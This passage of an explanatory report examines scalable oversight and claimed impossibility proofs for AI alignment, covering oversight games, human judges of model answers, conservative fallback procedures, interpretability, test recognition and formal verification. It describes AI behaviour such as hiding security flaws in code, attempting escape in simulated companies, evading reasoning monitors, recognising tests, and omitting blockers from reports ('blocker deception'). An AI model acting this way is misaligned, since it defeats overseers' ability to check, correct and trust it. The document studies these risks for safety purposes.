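| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. If the game had been even between models of equal ability, one step would have succeeded about 1% of the time and two steps about 0.8%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. Step-by-step oversight therefore helps only if the task gives the overseer some advantage.

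### Results from four oversight games

Models played four games that resemble oversight more closely. The team fitted lines to the results and calculated the chance of success at a gap of 400 general points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What happens | What greater ability does | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A judge hears two debaters argue for opposite answers. | It helps the judge but barely changes the debaters' results. | 51.7% |
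| Mafia | Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. | It helps both sides, but the villagers more. | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault that a programmer has hidden in a program. | It helps the programmer more than the reviewer. | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company. | It helps the monitor but barely changes the AI's results. | 9.4% |

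The 51.7% success rate in Debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It can't be compared directly with the rates in the other games, where a Guard playing at random almost never wins. Success generally falls further as the capability gap grows, and in Debate it levels off near 50%.

In three of the games, greater ability helps the Guard more than it helps Houdini. But the Guard starts out less capable in these calculations, so it also loses more by being behind. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helps Houdini more, because a stronger programmer produces working faults more often. However, working faults from stronger models were no harder for reviewers to spot than those from weaker ones.

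A gap of 400 points is also wider than any the team could test directly. Their strongest model had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1377 and their weakest 1103, a difference of 274. The reported rates come from extending straight lines beyond the data, and a superintelligence could be far outside the range where those lines hold.

None of the four games measures whether people could oversee a real superintelligence. The models played Houdini because researchers told them to, and pretending to escape is very different from escaping. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Real overseers, however, can change the rules, for instance by refusing to use work they can't check. The results are more useful as a guide to designing oversight. Developers should look for tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the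 system.

Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic games could eventually produce an estimate of the risk that people lose control. The total risk also depends on how often people have to take it. If each round of oversight has a chance *p* of failing permanently, and the rounds are independent, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) rounds. With *p* at 1%, this is about 69 rounds, which would take 69 years at one round a year but less than six years at one a month.

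### When the judge is a person

Recchia and colleagues question even the encouraging part of the Debate result. The questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. A judge supervising a superintelligence would face questions whose answers it did not know.

To see how people handle such questions, the team asked 192 participants about medicine, two areas of law, and grammar in Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, discussed them with an older OpenAI model, and could then revise their answers. The model had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model every time. They caught some of its mistakes but also rejected some of its correct answers.

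Half the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. For instance, people who confirmed one claim in an answer may have become surer of its conclusion.

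Half the group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, so the questions didn't help. A separate group of ten people who used only web search also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that judges do better alone, but the result is a good reason to test whether judges should form their own view before seeing a model's answer.

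Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people may have done well partly by using their own answers when they knew them and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy will work less well as models come to know nearly everything that the people overseeing them know.

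The participants weren't experts in the subjects, and the models were far weaker than current ones, so these percentages don't directly apply to specialists overseeing a new system. The bias could still affect specialists. Someone checking whether a model is aligned will usually know that it claims to be aligned, and may expect a system that is excellent at everything else to be right about this too.

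### Falling back on caution

A judge who can't tell whether an action is safe can choose a safer one instead. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turned this idea into a procedure. An agent proposes several actions and gives each a score, *U*. One of the options is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers then rate every option, and the procedure adds up how far their ratings of an action differ from their ratings of the default. It picks the action with the highest value of

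*U* − *λ* × (total difference),

where *λ* sets how cautious the system is.

Suppose a plan scores 0.9, the default scores 0.3, and the overseers' ratings differ by a total of 2. If *λ* is 0.1, the plan's adjusted score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the agent goes ahead. If *λ* is 0.4, the adjusted score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the agent falls back on the default. The overseers don't have to understand the plan fully or agree about what is wrong with it for the agent to reject it.

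Nobody has to guess the right value of *λ* either, because the procedure raises it after each harmful action and lowers it slightly after each harmless one. With a target harm rate of 5% and the settings from one of the experiments, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to bring *λ* back to where it was before a harmful one, which keeps harm to about one action in 20 in the long run. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate won't exceed the target even if an adversary chooses the situations.

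They tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent produced three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in its most thorough one. A weaker model reviewed and rated every solution ten times. With a 5% target, flawed code got through in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55.0% when the agent always used its most thorough solution. But the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, barely above the 12.0% solved by the cautious default alone.

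This is strong evidence that weaker overseers can limit a stronger, hostile agent, though doing so greatly reduces the useful work that gets done. The procedure also depends on people finding out afterwards whether an action was harmful. If nobody notices the harm, the procedure counts the action as harmless and becomes less cautious. If reports of harm arrive up to 100 actions late, the guaranteed limit over the first 1,000 actions rises by as much as ten percentage points.

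Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It learns from failures, so it works only if people survive them and remain in charge. For actions that nobody could undo, the cautious default has to be in place before any harm occurs.

### Looking inside the model

Overseers would have less need to judge a system's actions if they could see what it was thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check this text for signs of trouble. But the text is not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

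Models' reports on their own work can be incomplete too. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, OpenAI's new models more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it tested the models, calls this "blocker deception." Adding instructions to the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. A model might leave out an obstacle because training rewarded answers that looked complete, not necessarily because it is working against anyone.

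*Interpretability* research tries to read a model's internal activity directly. For example, a model asked which river flows through the capital of France may represent "Paris" internally before answering "the Seine", without ever writing "Paris". The Jacobian lens is a tool for finding such hidden steps. It calculates how small changes in a model's internal activity would affect later stages, averages these effects over a lot of text, and uses the result to translate the activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity and mostly ignores those that translate badly. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

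Researchers can check a reading like "Paris" because they wrote the puzzle and know its answer. A reading of an aim that nobody knew the model had is much harder to check. A tool that works well on puzzles could still miss such an aim or show one that isn't there.

Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that the team had shifted from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could help within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that turn internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but its interpretability team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

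An imperfect tool can still help as a second layer. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous plans and another misses 30%, together they miss only 3%, provided their failures are independent. They may not be, since a plan unusual enough to get past one monitor may well get past the other.

### Tests that the system recognises

Developers rely heavily on tests to decide how much freedom to give a model. A test is good evidence only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

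To see why this matters, suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes. An unsafe one passes if it recognises the test, which happens with probability *r*, and fails otherwise. After one pass, the chance that the model is safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*r*) = 1 / (1 + *r*).

If unsafe models recognise one test in ten, a pass raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 91%. If they recognise nine in ten, a pass raises it only to 53%. Twenty passes would then raise it to 89%, provided that an unsafe model's chance of recognising each test was independent of the others. But if a feature shared by all the tests lets the model recognise them, twenty passes provide no more evidence than one.

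A perfectly safe model may also recognise a test, and doing so isn't misconduct. Developers can make recognition less useful to an unsafe model by making tests more like real work, or by testing the model on a random sample of its real tasks, as Carlsmith suggests for training. Even then, an unsafe model may find an opportunity so good that the risk of being caught no longer deters it.

### When oversight holds

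A weaker judge can oversee a system reasonably well if the gap in capability is small, if the work is easy to check, or if the system isn't working against the judge. Any of these can partly make up for the lack of another. The proof checker Lean is as reliable on a superintelligence's proof as on a student's, so a large gap matters little when the work has an exact specification. If a system is honest about its doubts and explains its reasoning, people can use its help to review work they couldn't judge alone, though they will still miss some of its honest mistakes.

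The hardest case is a much more capable system that works against its overseers on tasks nobody can check. Neither debate nor step-by-step oversight has been shown to work there, and interpretability tools aren't reliable enough to use instead. People can still refuse to act on such a system's output. For example, the city can reject the water plan and keep its old pipes. Refusing protects the city only if the system can't carry out the plan another way, and it means giving up much of the benefit of building the system.

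Developers who rely on a system not being hostile still need to find out whether it is, and oversight is one of the main ways to do so. Carlsmith proposes testing a system at each new level of ability, which would let developers gather evidence while it is only slightly more capable than its judges. If the system behaved well in those early tests because it recognised them as tests, developers may not discover their mistake until the gap in ability is too large for them to correct it.

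## What perfect alignment means and whether it has been proved impossible

Developers would depend much less on oversight if they could prove in advance that a system would always do what they wanted. Several papers argue that this is mathematically impossible. The classic theorems they rely on are correct, but rule out less than the papers' titles suggest, partly because people use "perfect alignment" to mean several different things.

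### Target, conduct and proof

Suppose a hospital buys a pump that delivers a painkiller and must never give more than 4 milligrams in any hour. Someone who wants the pump to be perfectly aligned may be asking for any of these:

- a complete target, which settles what is acceptable in every possible situation
- perfect conduct, so that the pump meets the target in every situation it could encounter
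- a proof that its conduct is perfect

A pump might never exceed the limit even though nobody has proved that it won't. If engineers did prove it, the limit might still be too high for a newborn. Changing the target to "give each patient the right amount of pain relief" would still leave it incomplete, because doctors disagree about how much drowsiness is worth accepting for less pain.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) represents a complete target as a *judge function*, which takes a system's input and output and returns True if the output is acceptable and False otherwise. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right target outer alignment, and the problem of making a system meet it inner alignment. The best-known impossibility proofs assume that someone has already written a perfect target, and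 concern whether anyone could check that a system meets it.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until it reaches a negative number. You can't always find out which kind you have by waiting, because a program that has run for a year might stop tomorrow. Determining whether a program will stop on a given input is called the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single program can solve it for every possible program and input.

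To see why, suppose someone has written such a program and called it Halts. We can then write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code. Contrary then runs forever if the prediction is that the program would stop, and stops if the prediction is that it would run forever. When Contrary runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts for that run, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

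In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the letter X. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are often easy to check. But always meeting a stated target is a property of behaviour, so no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it is perfectly aligned.

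### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give a proof of this kind about harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can take any program and input, and always say correctly whether the run would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Run *T* in isolation, so that it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and, if that run ever stops, carries out a procedure that harms people.
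4. HaltHarm then harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise harms nobody.
5. So by asking Harm about HaltHarm, we can find out whether *T* stops on *I*.
6. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run every possible program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

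"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as stopping a system whenever it would harm people and *allowing it to run otherwise*. Never switching the system on would prevent all the harm it could do, but wouldn't meet this definition. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one, but not a cautious checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program, *T*, and harms people if *T* stops. A cautious checker would reject HaltHarm because it contains a procedure for harming people, and wouldn't need to know whether *T* stops. If *T* never stops, the checker has rejected a harmless program, but little is lost.

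Alfonseca and colleagues have themselves narrowed their claim a little. In the abstract of their 2016 draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they called containment impossible in principle, while in the published abstract they call "total containment" impossible in principle. They also accept in the published paper that, in the best case, people could judge whether a machine is harmful with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

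### Every program and this program

People may be able to check a particular program even if no checker is right about every program. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. In the same way, people can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

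Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment is, and it also illustrates CSER's point. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops, among machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. Even the five-state case was still open in 2021, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 machines. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a computer-checked proof. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, undecidability allows an answer for any given size, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the size grows.

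CSER's reply needs a qualification, because a single program can raise an undecidable question if it accepts any code as input and runs it. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every piece of code you might give the Python interpreter, whether running it will delete your files. Under Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption, the same kind of problem would arise for a superintelligence.

CSER answers that a system able to run any program need not do so. A person with pencil and paper could work through any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle because of that. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code, though this would give up a lot, since today's AI agents write and run code all the time. A milder restriction is to run their code with a time limit and no permission to touch important files, so that people don't have to predict everything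 it will do. CSER accepts that complex programs may still have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice, and considers this a potentially great source of risk.

### The argument from Gödel

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a program could list its axioms. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, combine this result with Turing's and conclude that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. The group, led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, had set out the reasoning in a preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

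1. A generally intelligent AI must be able to run any program.
2. A system that powerful works within a formal framework in which some truths have no proof.
3. It will encounter such truths and have to act on rules of thumb or outside data, which may make its behaviour unpredictable.
4. Any larger framework that people use to constrain it will also be incomplete.
5. So no finite series of controls can guarantee that it is aligned.

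The argument goes wrong by inferring unacceptable behaviour from unpredictable behaviour. You can't predict a strong chess program's next move, but you can be sure it will be legal. An AI that sets doses for the hospital pump may be unable to prove some theorem about numbers and still never exceed its limit of 4 milligrams. Incompleteness also means only that *some* truths have no proof within a given framework, so it may still be easy to prove that this pump stays within its limit.

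The preprint also gives a proof based on the halting problem. The proof uses an agent that simulates another program while it works. The agent's answers settle if that program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell whether any given agent's answers will settle could therefore solve the halting problem. But whether an agent's answers settle doesn't determine whether they are aligned. An agent that always orders a lethal dose settles immediately, and one that alternates forever between two polite greetings never settles. As with Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, the lack of a test that works for all agents doesn't mean that every agent is misaligned.

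### Building a system that meets its target

Melo and colleagues accept that no program can check every AI for alignment. They conclude that developers should design systems that are guaranteed to satisfy the judge function, instead of training a system and then trying to verify it. If the components provably have a property, and the methods of combining them provably preserve it, then any system built this way also has that property.

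Their simplest example is a neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always halts because each layer does a fixed amount of work. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all and apply the judge function to each output. In practice, an input of only 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, would require roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> runs, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

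A filter makes this exhaustive check unnecessary. The judge function checks each output the network produces, and if it rejects one, the system instead returns a stock answer that the judge function accepts. The system then never releases an unacceptable output, whatever the network has learned. In the hospital, a simple circuit could add up the past hour's doses and block any dose that would bring the total above 4 milligrams, even if nobody understood the AI choosing the doses.

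The filter needs a finished output to examine. A language model could go on producing text indefinitely, and an agent that calls the model repeatedly might never finish even if every call does. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a penalty from the system's reward that grows with running time. If the reward is never more than 100 and the penalty after *t* minutes is *e*<sup>0.1*t*</sup>, the penalty exceeds any possible reward after about 46 minutes. The penalty works only if the system prefers to avoid it, whereas the counter works regardless of the system's preferences.

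The construction shows that provably, perfectly aligned systems can exist, as long as a program can check the target and every situation has at least one acceptable output. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't guarantee it, and they note that someone could use similar methods to build a provably *misaligned* system.

They also acknowledge that in practice the main difficulty is writing the judge function. The hospital's circuit works because the limit is a number, but "acts in our interest" has no exact specification. A judge function that checked each output separately could also miss harm caused by a hundred acceptable outputs together. In the terms used here, the filter is also a form of control over the network inside it, which may still be trying to give 10 milligrams.

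Defenders of the impossibility claim can answer that nobody builds advanced AI with proofs like these. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as some that control trains. But they think it is no use for a superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. People would want such a system to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and Alfonseca and colleagues think a system restricted enough to verify couldn't work on those problems.

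Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that training relies on a finite number of examples or principles and does not guarantee good behaviour in other situations. Checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is also NP-complete, so in the worst case every known method becomes impractically slow as the network grows.

This is a strong reason not to expect proofs about everything a large language model might do. But it depends on how companies build AI and what they would lose by building it differently, and a future method could change that. Großmann concedes that worst-case results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". He argues only that nobody can provide general guarantees for open-ended use. Developers can still prove properties of the circuit that limits the doses without proving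 anything about the AI that chooses them.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though it may take far too long. But a system that rewrites its own program turns into a different system, so he thinks a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. He then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a certain logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures.

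This argument has the same gap as the one from Rice's theorem. No algorithm can settle all such statements, but people can prove many of them, such as that every finite queue of two or more people has someone at the front. The objection also concerns exhaustive checking, whereas a filter examines only the outputs the system produces and doesn't have to anticipate every program the system might become. The filter does have to be protected so that the system can't rewrite or remove it.

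Gumbau Mezquita's main new theorem is about the rule that turns a system's current program into its next one. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether applying the rule leaves the program's safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to staying safe instead of being safe.

One condition of the theorem is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. That is a reasonable assumption about unrestricted self-modification, but developers can choose a rule that doesn't meet this condition. For example, they could let a system replace its program only after a fixed checker, which the system can't alter, has accepted a proof that the new program meets the same target. The system would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict which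 changes are possible, and that the system would then be less able to improve itself.

He presents the result as a choice between safety and generality, in which only narrow AI can have a permanent safety certificate. But he counts a system as narrow once it has stopped changing what it computes, so the conclusion is partly true by definition. A system that outperformed every scientist but never rewrote its program would count as narrow.

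Gumbau Mezquita also proves that tests can't replace a proof. For any finite set of tests fixed in advance, there is a program that answers correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. This doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a program, though a model that detects when people are testing it could behave similarly. He says his results don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

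Gumbau Mezquita takes the word "unverifiability" from Yampolskiy, who used it in 2017 for the limits on checking mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents. Yampolskiy's case for pessimism combines many such limits. One is a regress, since whatever verifies an AI needs verifying too, and so does whatever verifies that. Gumbau Mezquita turns this regress into a theorem about towers of supervisors. If every supervisor is a general AI that modifies itself, no finite tower gives an unconditional guarantee.

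But a supervisor needn't be as complex as the system it checks if it can require that system to supply a proof. The core of a proof checker such as Lean is small enough for many experts to examine, and it doesn't rewrite itself. Some doubt always remains, because the experts could be mistaken or the hardware could fail. That doubt is enough to support Yampolskiy's view that AI will never be *completely* safe, but lifts and banks' accounting software aren't completely safe either.

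*On Controllability of AI* also contains a short argument against perfect obedience. Yampolskiy imagines ordering an AI to disobey. If it obeys the order, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. So no system can follow every order that can be put into words, but the argument does little to show that a system can't follow every order that makes sense. In a 2012 passage that Alfonseca and colleagues quote, he drew a much stronger practical conclusion from the difficulty of verification, that an AI should never leave its confinement "regardless of circumstances". That advice depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which we can't learn from a theorem about computation.

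### The proofs do not mention preferences

HaltHarm has no preferences. It runs one program and then another, and there is no way to tell in every case whether it will reach the second. The theorems of Turing and Rice apply equally to spreadsheets, video games and programs that sort lists. Even if training gave every AI exactly the preferences its makers intended, it would still be impossible to write a checker that was right about every program.

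These proofs therefore can't show that having its own preferences makes a system impossible to control or align. By definition, an unintended preference rules out perfect alignment with the makers' intentions, but it doesn't rule out every guarantee about what the system does. Even if an AI had formed a strong preference for larger doses, the circuit could still provably keep the pump under its limit.

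Misaligned AI need not intend harm. Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues think that misalignment is mathematically inevitable but that AI is unlikely to develop an intention to harm humanity, because it lacks the evolutionary history that gave people their drives. In their preprint, they allow that AI systems may develop some preferences on their own, which people might not understand. They expect the main danger to come from people who misuse AI.

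### When people disagree about the target

Großmann instead argues that perfect alignment lacks a complete target, because human values differ between people and often conflict. He cites work that uses results from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, to show that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a town asks an AI to build whatever most people want, and three equally large groups rank the options like this:

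| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | park | clinic | school |
| B | clinic | school | park |
| C | school | park | clinic |

Suppose an AI is asked to build whichever a town's majority prefers: a park, a clinic or a school. Two thirds of the town prefer the park to the clinic, two thirds prefer the clinic to the school, and two thirds prefer the school to the park. Whatever the AI builds, most people would rather have had something else. Greater intelligence or goodwill wouldn't help, because the majority's preferences don't determine which one to build.

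The town could choose a procedure instead, such as a lottery between the three options, and ask the AI to follow it. Großmann discusses a proposal like this, to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds it more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but points out that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

Values also change over time, and AI may help to change them. Großmann calls this *performative target shift*. Suppose a family lets an assistant answer messages from friends. At first they want it to handle only practical matters, but after five years they are happy for it to send condolences too. The assistant is then doing exactly what they now want, though it is badly misaligned by their original standards. If its behaviour caused the change, it has become better aligned partly by changing what they want.

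Großmann thinks developers should avoid this problem by fixing the target in advance. Otherwise people can call a system misaligned whenever something later goes wrong. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers might have been delighted. If Transformers eventually caused severe harm, it would be odd to conclude that the AI had been misaligned all along. But by 2030 people may no longer accept a target they fixed in 2000, so a system could stay perfectly aligned with that target while doing things nobody wants any more.

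These arguments show that "human values" is not yet a target that a system could meet perfectly, but not that every target has this problem. The hospital can state its dose limit completely, and the limit doesn't change when people's tastes do. The difficulty grows as developers ask a system to make broader decisions for people.

### Many systems instead of one perfect system

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues consider perfect alignment impossible, so they propose having many AI systems with different, partly overlapping goals. They call this variety *agentic neurodivergence* and compare it to the diversity of a natural ecosystem. If one system became harmful, others could oppose it, and people could side with whichever systems were closest to human interests.

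Their preprint argues that the chance of all the systems becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. More systems therefore help if the others can stop a harmful one in time, and make things worse if a single system can do irreparable damage. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since many models learn from similar text. The preprint suggests shared biases in training data as a reason the models in its experiment behaved alike.

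For that experiment, the group ran debates on ten ethical questions, such as whether countries should adopt a universal basic income. It ran them once with models it classed as proprietary, such as ChatGPT, and once with open models. A human expert tried to provoke the proprietary models, while the group instructed two of the open models to provoke the rest. The debates produced 1,029 comments. The researchers scored how stable each model's opinions were by tracking changes in the meaning, complexity and emotional tone of its comments.

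The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, and their comments fell into at most five groups by meaning. The open models changed their opinions much more often, and their comments fell into more than 12 groups. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports the researchers' interpretation that the rigid models would be harder to correct if they had already gone wrong, and that the variety among the open models makes the whole ecosystem more resilient.

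The experiment supports the finding about variety better than the conclusion about resilience. The models only talked, so no system had to stop another from doing anything harmful. The two sets of debates also used different models and different provocateurs, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference in results. Because the provocateurs pushed aggressive or extreme views, a model that gives way to them is easy to talk out of a good opinion, though it might also be easy to talk out of a bad one.

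Großmann worries more about what happens when many systems interact, even if each is well aligned. Suppose 100,000 people ask their assistants to object to a new road, and each assistant writes a detailed, truthful 40-page letter. Every assistant has done what its user wanted, but the planning office can no longer function. Großmann also cites a study in which teams of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. The teams used models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

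He grants that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Whether the road example involves a failure of alignment depends on the target. All 100,000 assistants met the target if it was to do what the user wants, but not if it included the interests of everyone who relies on the planning office. Developers can choose the broader target, but the assistants then have to weigh one person's wishes against another's, which brings back the disagreement about values.

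### Perfect and reliable

Most technology is useful without being perfect, and Großmann agrees that many uses of AI don't require perfect alignment. But he objects that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million actions and takes a billion actions a day, it fails a thousand times a day.

Whether that is tolerable depends largely on whether people can undo a single failure. A hotel-booking system that gives a thousand people a day the wrong room can be tolerable if the company refunds them, but even one release of a dangerous virus is too many.

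For irreversible failures, the relevant measure is the chance that one ever happens. A system that takes a billion actions a day for ten years takes about 3.65 trillion actions. To keep the chance of even one such failure below 1%, it would have to fail less than about once in 365 trillion actions. Testing can't establish a rate that low. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in *N* actions, testers need about 3*N* trials without a failure, because (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>3*N*</sup> is about 5%. Three million trials are enough for a rate of one in a million, but a rate of one in 365 trillion would take more than a quadrillion.

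Limiting what the system can do makes the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose developers restrict its access so that only one action in a billion could do anything irreversible. It would then have one dangerous opportunity a day, or about 3,650 in ten years. To keep the total risk below 1%, it would have to fail on fewer than about one in 365,000 of them, which testers could establish with about 1.1 million trials. The trials would have to resemble the real opportunities closely, and the system would have to behave the same way in both.

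These calculations treat failures as independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws. Großmann also warns that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many others, and that competition may favour behaviour that is effective but less aligned. An average of a thousand failures a day could therefore mean a thousand scattered mistakes every day, or almost none for years and then millions in one afternoon after an update reaches every copy at once. A refund department could handle the scattered mistakes, but millions at once might do lasting damage even if any one of them would have been reversible.
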